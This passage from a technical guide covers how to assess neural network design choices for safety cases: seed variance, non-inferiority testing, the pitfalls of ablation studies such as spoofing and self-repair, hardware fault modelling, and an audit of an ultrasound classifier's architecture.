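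If the designers remove a component only when the network passes a non-inferiority test in all four conditions, they don't need to correct for running four tests, because one wrong pass isn't enough to remove the component. But if they try removing each of six components and drop whichever ones pass, the chance of at least one wrong removal increases with each component they test.

A correction works only if the designers count every test, which is another reason to fix the endpoint, the subset of images and any cutoff in advance. Krishnamachari also recommends reporting secondary endpoints whatever the results and writing rules for failed runs beforehand. A team may exclude a run because the computer crashed, but not because the miss rate was high, and it should report how many runs it excluded. Picking the best seed is another hidden choice, which Le and Cao describe as tuning the seed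 after validation.

Comparing models without a statistical test can produce false claims of improvement. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from a 2023 conference. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13% of the image classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers (on outlining structures in images) tested for statistical significance. Using typical values for how often two models agree, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that the chance of a false claim exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. The median gain in accuracy was one percentage point, and the median classification test set had 500 images, at most an eighth of the number needed to support a gain that small.

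Reusing a test set also creates false gains. Suppose 20 variants of the detector are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The best of the 20 will look about 1.1 points better than it is, which is more than twice the depth branch's average benefit.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) measured how much of this luck carries over to new data. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds and split the test images in half. The best network on one half was no better than average on the other, and the top quarter were only 0.02 percentage points better. He found exceptions where training was unstable or the test images came from a different source than the training images. In Le and Cao's results, certified robustness on two halves of a test set was strongly correlated for handwritten digits, but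 much less so for pictures of frost on Mars.

The remedy is to keep the verification data out of every choice. For a car, though, those data may not be independent of the training data even when the images are divided by journey. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares a common way of dividing driving data with one that keeps training and test locations apart. Under the common division, one planner scored 6.0 points higher and another 3.8, and the inflation was concentrated in places covered by a drive in the training data. It appeared in every pairing of seeds, so more seeds would only have made the researchers more confident in an inflated score.

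### A training recipe and an installed network

An interval across seeds describes the average result of a training recipe on a particular body of data. The car will contain one network with frozen weights. Suppose the designers run hundreds of seeds and confirm that the depth branch helps by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between pairs. In about one pair in five, the camera-only network would still be better. More seeds narrow the interval for the average but don't reduce the scatter of individual networks. From the original five pairs, the 95% range for the next pair is

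0.5 ± 2.78 × 0.604 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 0.5 ± 1.84,

or −1.3 to 2.3 points.

Bouthillier and colleagues note that when two networks already exist, the only source of variation is the test data, so their analysis of training runs doesn't apply. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) provides a non-inferiority test for this situation that allows for clustered data, such as many images from one journey. The designers could use it to compare the network they intend to install with a particular camera-only network.

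*MOVER* also reports this kind of interval. It resampled 150 test scenes and found that one trained planner's predicted positions were on average 39 millimetres more accurate than another's, with an interval from 30 to 47 millimetres. That interval accounts for the choice of scenes but not for how the difference might change if the planners were retrained. Designers need an interval across training seeds to defend their choice of architecture, and an interval across scenes to describe the network they install.

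Neither interval covers conditions missing from the data. If all the test journeys come from one city in summer, running a thousand seeds and resampling every journey won't show the designers how the depth branch performs in snow. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small simulated worlds, includes the variation between maps only when it makes claims about new maps, because that variation cancels out when every agent faces the same ones. A pedestrian detector will always face new streets, so its interval should include the variation between streets.

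## What does disabling parts of a trained network reveal?

When the designers zeroed the pedestrian detector's depth branch, misses rose from 40 to 310 per thousand, which showed that this particular network relies on that branch. A fixed-weight ablation like this needs no training, so a team can repeat it for every layer or even every unit, but interpreting the results is much harder than obtaining them.

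### Running the experiment

The designers choose a single unit, a layer or a whole branch to disable. They run the test set through the intact network and record its output for every image. Then they run the same images again, overwriting the chosen units' outputs in code, and compare the two runs image by image. If they pick the units or the replacement values at random, they repeat the second run with many different draws.

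Ablation studies should split their results by class and by condition. Meyes and colleagues zeroed the 20 units in the first hidden layer of their digit recogniser one at a time. Disabling unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, with losses of more than 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 but less than 10 on 0, 2, 3 and 5. Disabling unit 19 lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly on the digit 1. Disabling unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on 5s by 5.7 points.

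An overall score can hide the loss of a whole class. If only ten of 1,000 test pedestrians use wheelchairs, a detector that stops detecting wheelchair users will see its overall score drop by at most one percentage point.

### What to put in place of the missing signal

Zero seems the natural way to represent a missing part, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. If a unit's output normally lies between 4 and 6, later layers have never had to deal with a zero from it. The usual alternatives have problems of their own:

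| Replacement | What later layers receive | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The same zeros for every image | Zero may lie far outside the normal range |
| Average over many images | A typical value for each unit | No single image may produce all these averages together |
| Value from another image | A realistic signal about the wrong scene | It may contradict the signals from the rest of the network |
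| Optimised constant | The fixed value that does the least damage | A real failure will probably do more damage |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage that ablation can cause. Deletion removes information about the current input, while spoofing inserts false information. If designers replace the depth signal from a street where a pedestrian is present with one from an empty street, later layers lose the distance to the pedestrian and also receive evidence that nobody is there. Some of the resulting missed detections come from the false evidence, so they don't show that the network needed the true distance.

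To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)).

M(x) is the intact network's output for input x, M(x, a) is its output when the part's value is fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. No replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage on average than the best constant a, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and can't do better than the best one in it.

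Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, by having it complete sentences with the right name. For the median component, the optimised constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as averages and 17.7% as much as values from other inputs. Nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeros was therefore spoofing. An engineer can use the optimised constant to measure how much the network needs the depth information, but testing what happens when the scanner fails requires feeding the branch whatever a failed scanner sends.

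Even values taken from real inputs can combine into a state that no input produces. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first value of one with the second value of the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside it, √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common methods of intervention pushed networks outside their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But if the unnatural state activates pathways that ordinary inputs never use, the experiment measures a computation that never happens on the road.

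A large drop in accuracy may also reflect where the disturbance enters the network. Kousar and Zia (2026) controlled for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. They replaced the output of one block of an image classifier with its average and measured the drop in accuracy on 50,000 images. They then applied a disturbance of the same size at the same place, but shuffled it so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. For the block whose removal did the most harm, the real ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 points and the shuffled one by 1.29. Across all 12 blocks of the smallest model, the average difference between the real and shuffled drops was close to zero, well within the 0.1-point margin they had set before the main runs.

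A team that ranked these blocks by damage would have mistaken a list of the network's fragile points for a list of its most important blocks. The control can detect a difference between real and shuffled damage when one exists. In DeiT-Small, an older classifier, the two differed significantly in seven of 12 layers.

### Three detectors, three reactions

Hütten and colleagues compared DETR with two of its successors. In Deformable DETR, attention layers process a few chosen points instead of the whole image. In DINO, the encoder also passes likely object positions to the decoder. All three networks were trained on the same collection of everyday photographs.

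The researchers damaged four parts of each network: the encoder's self-attention, which relates regions of the image to one another; the decoder's self-attention, which relates candidate objects to one another; the cross-attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's results; and the queries, which are learned values from which the decoder starts its search. In each part, they zeroed 5, 15, 30 or 50% of the values, with 100 random selections at each level. They scored box fit and object classification separately. Results in the table are for 50% unless marked otherwise.

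| Damaged part | DETR | Deformable DETR | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | Box fit falls by 39 points | About half DETR's loss | Minor loss |
| Decoder cross-attention | Box fit falls by 26 points | Smaller loss of box fit, classification unaffected | Box fit falls, classification improves |
| Decoder self-attention | Almost no loss | Almost no loss | More effect than in the other two |
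| Queries | Box fit falls by 9 points | Similar loss, with 6 points gone at 5% damage | No loss, even with all content queries zeroed |

When Hütten and colleagues damaged one block of DINO at a time, its performance hardly changed, which suggests that many blocks contribute to its function. An engineer who had studied only DETR would have been wrong about DINO, even though both models belong to the same family and do the same task.

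DINO's content queries appeared to have little effect in the trained network. Zeroing all of them raised box fit by 0.03 points and classification by 1.15. The researchers then trained DINO again with these queries fixed at zero from the start. It reached 81.08% on box fit and 86.9% on classification, compared with 81.63% and 85.45% for a network they had trained with ordinary queries. They concluded that the queries help early in training and then go unused. The evidence that the finished network does not rely on them is strong, but the evidence that they help training is weaker, since the researchers report one training run of each version and the 0.55-point gap in box fit might come from the random seed.

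### When later layers hide the damage

Disabling a part that contributes a great deal to the output can leave the output almost unchanged, because later layers compensate for its absence. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied it in a language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts that called for a fact. Each layer of such a model adds to a running total, from which the model calculates a score for each possible next word. The researchers could therefore measure a layer's direct contribution to the favoured word's score and compare it with the drop in that score when they disabled the layer.

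The drop in the favoured word's score was often much smaller than the disabled layer's contribution to it. When one attention layer was disabled, a later one contributed more, and layers that normally lowered the score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. The model had not been trained with units switched off at random, which might have taught it to cope with damage.

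Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer. They define

self-repair = change in score − change in direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of language model, but it was partial, and for a single head it varied widely from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports self-repair in models that make predictions from tables of data, though one of them typically failed to recover from damage to its early layers.

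Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give an example that should worry anyone looking for parts of a network to delete. GPT-2 small has to complete the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads normally help it supply "Mary". Disabling all three changes the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Disabling the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

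Gong and colleagues prove that examining parts one at a time in the intact network can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a useless part. They instead disable the main attention heads first and see which other heads then matter more than before. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

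Disabling part of a network can cause only a small loss even when no backup part switches on to replace it. Suppose one part adds 1.0 to the score of the right answer and a later part responds to the first part's output by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. If the first part is disabled, the later part no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what self-repair usually is. In four language models, they weakened an important signal by degrees. If later components switched on in an emergency, their contributions should have stayed level and then jumped. For 68 of 81 components, the contribution instead followed a straight line,

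contribution = b + γλ,

where λ is 1 for the intact signal and 0 when the signal is gone, and b and γ are constants for each component. In 52 of them γ was negative, so the component had been opposing the signal all along. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar opposition without disabling anything. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the layer before it had just added.

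The difference between the two explanations matters to a safety engineer because a backup provides some redundancy by doing the missing part's job. If the loss is small because of a counterweight, which can't do that job, the network has less redundancy than the small loss suggests.

A part may also look idle because the experiment never made the network use it. In Kousar and Zia's classifier, the early blocks seemed to add little of their own on clean images. On images with added random noise, disabling some of these blocks lowered performance by up to 4.1 points more than a shuffled disturbance of the same size did. Disabling blocks one at a time also hid their joint importance. Disabling all six attention blocks at once lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the six separate losses, while shuffled disturbances to the same six blocks lowered it by at most 7.8.

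### What a safety case can take from this

Fixed-weight ablation can explain part of what the delivered network does, which helps with EASA's explainability objectives. If silencing the depth branch increases misses at night but not by day, the designers have evidence that this network uses depth as they intended. They still don't know how it combines depth with the camera image, and the result could come from spoofing, where the replacement value misleads the rest of the network. They should check that the effect holds with several replacement values and exceeds the damage from a shuffled signal.

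The method can also reveal parts that do nothing useful. In the digit recogniser, four of the 20 units in the first hidden layer made little difference, and their incoming weights had barely changed from their random starting values. Meyes and colleagues found the same tendency across 400 units in 20 further networks, so checking the weights gives an easy second indication of whether a unit matters. Before the designers delete a part, they should also disable it together with any part that might compensate for its loss. In the digit recogniser, disabling one pair of units together caused more than half of the 6s to be misread, but disabling either unit alone did not.

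Meyes and colleagues argue that tolerance of structural damage will matter in applications such as autonomous driving and nuclear power plants, and that ablation can also be used to study this tolerance. However, removing units is only a rough first test of how a network handles hardware faults.

A weight of 0.5 can be stored as a standard 32-bit floating-point number. If radiation flips the lowest bit, the weight changes by about 0.00000006, which is negligible. If it flips the highest bit of the exponent, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can overwhelm every other value in the layer. Zeroing the weight simulates neither case. Quantisation limits the damage, since flipping one bit of an 8-bit whole number changes it by at most half its range.

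A single stuck circuit can also corrupt many units in many layers at once, because a processor uses the same multiplier for all of them. A fault may last for a single image or until someone replaces the chip.

A realistic fault model specifies which parts of the hardware can fail, in what way, for how long and how often. Engineers inject those faults into the final network, preferably on the processor that the car will use, and count the dangerous outputs. If a bit flips in the stored weights once every 10,000 hours, and one flip in 500 makes the detector miss pedestrians, the car has a dangerous fault of this kind about once every 5 million hours. An ablation study measures neither how often bits flip nor what fraction of the flips are dangerous.

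Zeroing is realistic in one case, when the hardware detects corrupted values and replaces them with zeros. A zero ablation then reproduces exactly what later layers will receive. Ablation can also help engineers decide where to inject faults first, since a layer that can't tolerate missing units probably can't tolerate wildly wrong values either. But a network that tolerates missing units may still handle wrong values badly.

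### One set of weights

Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more digit-recognition networks from different random starting weights. Recognising some digits tended to depend on a few units, while recognising others depended on many. But the pattern differed between networks, so a map of one network's units would be of little use for understanding another.

Lillian and colleagues looked for roles that reappear among a network's units when it is retrained. Their network controlled a robot that guides a metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. They trained it from scratch five times, divided the units of its second-to-last layer into ten groups, and zeroed one group at a time. For each group, they recorded how the robot's sideways and turning commands changed on 24 images. Removing a group shifted the commands in one direction, such as to the right, regardless of the image, but never completely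 destroyed the robot's ability to make a movement.

A clustering program sorted the 50 groups into six types, each with members from at least four of the five trainings. Similar roles therefore tended to reappear, although the networks' internal structures differed greatly. The types were not very distinct, with a score of 0.31 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation. An engineer might expect a retrained network to contain some group that steers right, but would have to search for that group again.

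Retraining can even remove a network's dependence on the disabled parts. In VGG-19, a large image classifier, Meyes and colleagues disabled a quarter of the filters in either of the two most important layers and then resumed training. After one pass through the training images, the network was within one percentage point of its original score. They repeated this until about 80% of the layer's filters were disabled, and the score was still within four points of the original. A car's network can't recover this way on the road if its weights are frozen.

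Some findings carry over from one trained network to another. DINO's content queries were inert both in the published network and in the one that Hütten and colleagues trained themselves, but only testing the second network could show this. If the manufacturer retrains the pedestrian detector on another winter's images, the figure of 310 misses was measured on the old network, and the engineers have to silence the depth branch again to find out how losing the scanner would affect the new one.

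## What did a full audit of one medical network's structure find?

In August 2026, Song and colleagues published an audit that applied both kinds of ablation to one medical network, using paired seeds and margins for tolerable losses. The network sorts ultrasound images into ten classes, each combining an organ and a finding, such as a malignant breast tumour. It has several design additions, each with a plausible purpose, and the researchers wanted to know which were worth keeping.

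### The network and its additions

Every version starts with the same backbone, a compact image network that had already learned from ordinary photographs. The full version adds five parts:

- An attention module gives some regions of the image more weight than others.
- A router sends each image to two of four small subnetworks, called experts, which can specialise in different kinds of image.
- A shared path processes every image in the same way, as a fallback.
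- A probe makes a preliminary classification and estimates its uncertainty.
- A gate mixes the experts' output with the shared path's.

The gate calculates a number g between 0 and 1 from the uncertainty of the router and the probe, and the mixture is

mixture = shared + g × (experts − shared).

Only the experts contribute at g = 1 and only the shared path at g = 0. The value of g is meant to fall when the router or the probe is uncertain.

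The full version also has an unusual training objective. Most classifiers learn by cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the right class. Evidential training instead treats the network's ten outputs as amounts of evidence, e₁ to e₁₀, none of them negative, and defines uncertainty as

u = 10/(10 + e₁ + … + e₁₀).

With no evidence for any class, u is 1, and with 90 units of evidence in total, it is 0.1. An unfamiliar image should produce little evidence and therefore high uncertainty. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) doubt that it works this way. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, they found that the model uncertainty these methods learn may not vanish even with infinite data. They concluded that when the methods help in practice, they do so despite estimating uncertainty poorly.

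### Six candidates and three rules

Song and colleagues compared the full network with two simpler ones. The expert-only network keeps the router and experts but lacks the attention module, probe, shared path and gate. The simple network replaces all five additions with one ordinary block of layers. The researchers widened that block until the simple network had 2.41 million weights, close to the full network's 2.44 million, so size could hardly explain a difference in results. They also trained a slim version of the simple network with 1.23 million weights.

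The researchers trained six combinations of structure and objective on 4,403 images of five organ groups, and three of the six on a larger collection of 16,520 images of three organ groups. They used the same ten seeds for every combination, which produced 60 networks on the smaller collection and 30 on the larger. The full network with evidential training was the reference. For each seed, they subtracted the reference's score from the candidate's, then calculated a 90% confidence interval for the average difference.

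| Measure | What it tells the designers | Rule for a simpler candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | How well the network balances missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the classes | Passes if the whole interval is above −0.01 |
| Calibrated loss | How little probability the network gives to the right class | Passes if the whole interval is below +0.02 |
| AUROC on unfamiliar images | How well low confidence identifies images of an organ absent from training | Vetoed if the interval reaches −0.03 or lower |

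The F1 score for one class is

F1 = 2 × hits/(2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

If a network finds 80 of 100 malignant tumours and wrongly labels 10 other images as malignant, its F1 for that class is 160/190, or 0.84. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the ten classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

The loss for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right class. It is 0.11 for a probability of 90% and 2.30 for a probability of 10%. Before calculating the loss, the researchers divided each network's outputs by a single number, the temperature, fitted on separate images. A temperature above 1 makes an overconfident network's probabilities less extreme without changing which class ranks first. The margin of 0.02 corresponds to a drop of about 2% in the typical probability of the right class, for example from 70% to 68.6%.

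For the third measure, the researchers used fetal scans with the smaller collection and lung scans with the larger. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

If the interval crosses the margin for macro-F1 or calibrated loss, the result is inconclusive and the candidate stays under consideration, but a candidate whose interval crosses the margin for unfamiliar images is vetoed. Song and colleagues describe all the margins as prespecified and say they fixed the rules before examining results from the larger collection. An assessor should ask for a dated record that covers the smaller collection too.

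### What the simpler networks lost

These are the average results on the smaller collection:

| Structure and training | Macro-F1 | Calibrated loss | AUROC, fetal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, evidential (reference) | 0.790 | 0.427 | 0.960 |
| Full, cross-entropy | 0.789, inconclusive | 0.373, pass | 0.948, no veto |
| Expert-only, evidential | 0.785, inconclusive | 0.432, pass | 0.961, no veto |
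| Simple, evidential | 0.778, inconclusive | 0.443, inconclusive | 0.961, no veto |
| Simple, cross-entropy | 0.783, inconclusive | 0.376, pass | 0.936, veto |
| Slim, cross-entropy | 0.789, inconclusive | 0.368, pass | 0.940, veto |

All five comparisons of macro-F1 were inconclusive, because the researchers could not show either that the additions helped or that a simpler network lost less than 0.01. On the larger collection, both simple networks scored slightly higher (0.923 with cross-entropy and 0.927 with evidential training) than the full one (0.912), but these comparisons were also inconclusive. The full network's score there varied about three times as much from seed to seed as the simple networks' scores.

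The researchers also trained the bare backbone with a single classification layer, which has 0.93 million weights. It averaged 0.785 over three seeds, so all the additions together coincided with a gain of about 0.005, half the margin. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) explains the same problem in drug trials. Regulators want the margin to be smaller than the established drug's whole benefit over a placebo, since otherwise a useless new drug could pass. By that standard, a margin of 0.01 is too wide to show that a simpler network preserves whatever the additions contribute. It can still show that the loss is acceptable for patients, provided somebody has justified 0.01 as the limit.

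The simple network with cross-entropy had a lower calibrated loss than the reference on both collections. The difference was −0.050 on each, with an interval from −0.071 to −0.030 on the smaller collection and from −0.104 to +0.004 on the larger. Because the second interval includes zero, the result on the larger collection is enough to pass but not to establish an improvement.

This comparison changes both the structure and the training objective. The full network did just as well when trained with cross-entropy, at 0.373, and both structures did worse with evidential training. The lower loss therefore seems to come from the objective, and the additions made little difference either way.

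Without the temperature adjustment, evidential training would have looked better on one measure, calibration error, which is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On the smaller collection, this error was initially 0.051 to 0.060 for the evidential networks and 0.077 to 0.085 for the others. After every network received the same adjustment, which fits a single number, the evidential networks had the higher error, at 0.039 to 0.044 compared with 0.025 to 0.031 for the others. Designers who skipped the adjustment might have kept evidential training for a benefit that the adjustment can provide on its own.

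The veto also depends on the training objective. On fetal scans, the simple network trained with cross-entropy had an AUROC 0.023 below the reference (interval −0.043 to −0.004). With evidential training, the same structure scored 0.961 and was not vetoed on either collection. The veto is therefore a reason for caution about cross-entropy, but little evidence for the router, the gate or the other additions.

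That caution needs a qualification, because the researchers measured confidence on unfamiliar images by the highest class probability rather than by u, the quantity that evidential training is meant to supply. They did this to compare all the networks on equal terms.

### Two tests of the gate

The researchers first tested the gate with a fixed-weight ablation, forcing g to 0 and then to 1 in three trained copies of the full network. The predicted class differed between the two settings for only 1.0% of images. Macro-F1 was 0.786 with the shared path alone, 0.788 with the experts alone and 0.787 with the gate working normally. Using only the experts also gave slightly better average results on every other measure the researchers reported for this comparison.

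This test largely avoids the problem of unnatural replacement values, because the later layers were trained with g fixed at 1 for the first five passes through the training data. The most likely explanation for the result is that the experts and the shared path had learned to produce nearly the same output, so it hardly mattered how the gate mixed them. However, the test covered only three trained networks, and the gate might matter in others.

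One part of the gate compares the probe's uncertainty about an image with its uncertainty about the others in the batch, the group of images that the computer processes together. A patient's result could therefore depend on which other images are in the batch. Song and colleagues tried batches of 1, 4, 16 and 32 images and found no change in any predicted class. The largest change in a top probability was about 0.003. A reviewer might still reasonably want this part removed, since it complicates testing and has no effect when a clinic processes images one at a time.

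For the retraining ablation, the researchers trained an expert-only network without the gate, shared path, probe and attention module. Macro-F1 changed by −0.0055 relative to the full network, with an interval from −0.0145 to +0.0036. Because the researchers removed all four parts together, the effects of a useful part and a harmful one could have offset each other. The expert-only network is also 13% smaller than the full one, so lost capacity may account for some of the difference.

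### How many seeds the audit needed

The result for the expert-only network is inconclusive because the interval crosses −0.01. Song and colleagues do not estimate how many seeds would have settled the question, but anyone can calculate it roughly from their interval. Half its width is 0.00905. The multiplier t for ten pairs and a 90% interval is 1.83, so the standard deviation of the differences is

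s ≈ 0.00905 × √10/1.83 ≈ 0.0156,

or about 0.016. For an 80% chance of passing with 90% intervals, Krishnamachari's formula becomes

n ≈ (2.49 × s/Δ)²,

where Δ is the margin minus the true loss, plus one or two pairs because s is itself an estimate. If removing the four parts does no harm, Δ is 0.01 and the audit needs about 17 pairs. If the true loss equals the observed 0.0055, Δ is only 0.0045 and it needs about 75. With ten pairs, the chance of passing was about 60% in the first case and 20% in the second, so an inconclusive result was always likely.

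On the larger collection, the same calculation for the simple network with cross-entropy gives a standard deviation of about 0.041. Even if the two networks were equally good, the researchers would have needed about 100 pairs to show that the loss was within the margin.

Planners usually assume the favourable case. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* (Totton, Julious and colleagues, 2024) found that 30 of the 37 trials that reported an assumed difference had set it to zero. The audit also used a lenient standard of proof. Its 90% intervals allow a 5% risk of wrongly passing a candidate exactly at the margin, while according to the review, guidelines for drug trials recommend 2.5%, or a 95% interval. Half the trials in the review also aimed for a 90% chance of success. Under both stricter conventions, the audit would need about 28 pairs in the favourable case and about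 130 in the other.

A 95% interval would also change some verdicts. On lung scans, the simple network with cross-entropy scored 0.013 above the reference, with an interval from −0.0295 to +0.0547, so its lower end was only 0.0005 above the veto threshold. At 95%, the lower end would be about −0.039, and the veto would then apply to both collections. The expert-only network's pass on calibrated loss would become inconclusive, but the simple network's two passes on that measure would remain.

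### Images from the same patients

The audit's intervals measure variation from retraining on the same images, not across new patients. Song and colleagues built both collections from public sources, which they report lacked verifiable patient identifiers. They could therefore keep each image file in only one subset, but could not ensure that all of a patient's images stayed in the same subset.

Al Shafi, Zunayed and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bidirectional Task Interaction for Joint Segmentation and Classification of Breast Ultrasound*, measured the overlap between training and test images in the two breast collections that the audit drew on. They split the images at random 1,000 times. An average of 32.5% of the test images in one collection had a duplicate in the training set, and 14.7% in the other had a duplicate or another image of the same patient there. They identified patients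 in the second collection from a table supplied with the data. That collection provides 927 of the audit's 4,403 images, so a partial check by patient looks possible.

The same flaw is common elsewhere in medical imaging. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental studies, found that only four of 16 publications reported dividing their data by patient. International medical device regulators include independent training and test data among their ten principles for machine learning, according to RAPS's *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (2025).

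Every candidate had the same images, so pairing cancels some of the inflation, but the overlap may also hide a difference between candidates. If many test images are easy because the networks have seen near-copies, the additions have less room to improve the results. Schumi and Wittes warn that carelessness tends to make non-inferiority easier to show, because most mistakes make two treatments look more alike.

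The researchers also did not test every combination. They never trained the expert-only network with cross-entropy, and they did not test the full network with cross-entropy on the larger collection. The second omission is unfortunate because this candidate passed on calibrated loss and was not vetoed on the smaller collection. Without that test, nobody knows whether the additions help a network trained with cross-entropy on the larger collection.

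### Whether to accept the simple network

Song and colleagues chose the simple network with cross-entropy and temperature adjustment, but only for images like those it had trained on. Its structure is easier to check, its calibrated loss passed on both collections, and the additions had shown no reliable benefit. It was also better at ranking its own errors, so if a hospital referred the least confident predictions to a doctor, it would on average make fewer mistakes among the rest. The researchers kept the full network as a reference because the veto ruled out an unconditional replacement.

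A network can be better at ranking its errors and worse at noticing unfamiliar images. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, after training 160 classifiers on fetal ultrasound. Networks trained to identify the scanner were best at detecting images from other hospitals, but networks trained to identify the diagnostic view were generally better for deciding which images to leave to a doctor.

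An assessor has good grounds to prefer the simple structure. The macro-F1 result is not enough to prove that simplification was harmless, but the designers don't have to prove that, because nobody had established that the additions were useful. The restriction to familiar images is harder to accept, because somebody has to enforce it. If a sonographer chooses the wrong setting, the network will still assign a fetal scan to one of its ten classes.

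Relying on the network's own confidence is risky for either structure. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier's confidence reflects which known label fits best. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck, because it never had to learn what distinguishes dogs.

A separate filter could detect images of the wrong kind instead. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical software company VUNO, tested one for photographs of the retina. The filter used 39 simple features, such as how round the picture was and whether its corners were dark. It correctly classified 99.9% of 15,234 images from a separate test collection, taking about 31 milliseconds for each. Ultrasound would probably be harder,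 because scans of different organs look more alike than a retina and a chest X-ray do.

The filter would also have to catch subtler differences than a wrong organ. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) distinguish between images from an entirely different medical field and images that resemble the training data, which are harder to detect. They treat a change of scanner as a further case. The audit's fetal and lung scans test only for unfamiliar organs.

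The definition of "familiar" may have to be narrow. Song and colleagues tested the full networks trained on the smaller collection on 648 breast images from the larger one, which came from another hospital. The networks mistook a breast for another organ in only 0.48% of cases, but they told benign from malignant tumours correctly in only 59.5%. About two-thirds of those images show benign tumours, so answering "benign" every time would have been more accurate. Song and colleagues did not run this test on the simple network. Before accepting the simple network, an assessor should ask for results on new patients from every hospital and type of scanner in the ODD, and for evidence that the filter rejects breast images from anywhere else.

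## Why can ablation not certify a network by itself?

Song and colleagues could use their audit to choose between two ultrasound networks, but a hospital would also need to know whether the chosen network is safe enough for patients. No ablation can establish this, however carefully engineers run it. Better experiments can provide some of the missing evidence, but other kinds of evidence are also needed.

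### The better network may still be unsafe

An ablation only ranks alternatives, so the better of two pedestrian detectors may still miss too many people. The designers can set an absolute limit, such as 45 misses per thousand, but the safety claim then depends on testing the finished network against that limit. That test doesn't require a comparison with the camera-only version.

The more dangerous network can also have the better average score. Suppose the full detector misses 40 pedestrians, 2 of them in the car's path, while a variant with a wider camera branch misses 36, 8 of them in the car's path. The variant has the better miss rate but overlooks four times as many people whom the car could hit. Designers can avoid this mistake by counting only the misses identified as dangerous by a hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for the ways a system could hurt someone.

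This endpoint is more relevant but leaves fewer cases to count. If 100 of the 1,000 test pedestrians are in the car's path, the difference between 2 and 8 misses could still be due to chance. The designers can collect more such cases on a test track or in simulation if they can show that the detector responds to a dummy or a computer-generated pedestrian much as it does to a real one.

They also need a way to combine results from conditions that they tested more heavily than the car will meet them. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate how often each small region of inputs will occur in use, and what share of the inputs in that region a classifier gets wrong. For regions with frequencies p₁, p₂ and so on, and error rates λ₁, λ₂ and so on,

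probability of error = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + …

A much coarser version has only two regions, dry weather and rain. Suppose a classifier makes one error in 10,000 images in dry weather and one in 1,000 in rain. If it rains 10% of the time, the total error rate is 0.00019, and rain causes more than half of the errors. If it rains 30% of the time, the total almost doubles, to 0.00037. The estimate is therefore only as good as the designers' knowledge of how people will use the system. An ablation can use the same total as its endpoint, so that the benefit of a branch that helps only in rain is weighted by how often it rains.

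### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose designers test two networks on separate sets of independent cases, again with a 5% risk of a false difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the true miss rates are p₁ and p₂, each network needs about

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²

cases, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². To tell a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000, this gives

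7.85 × 0.002995/0.001² ≈ 23,500.

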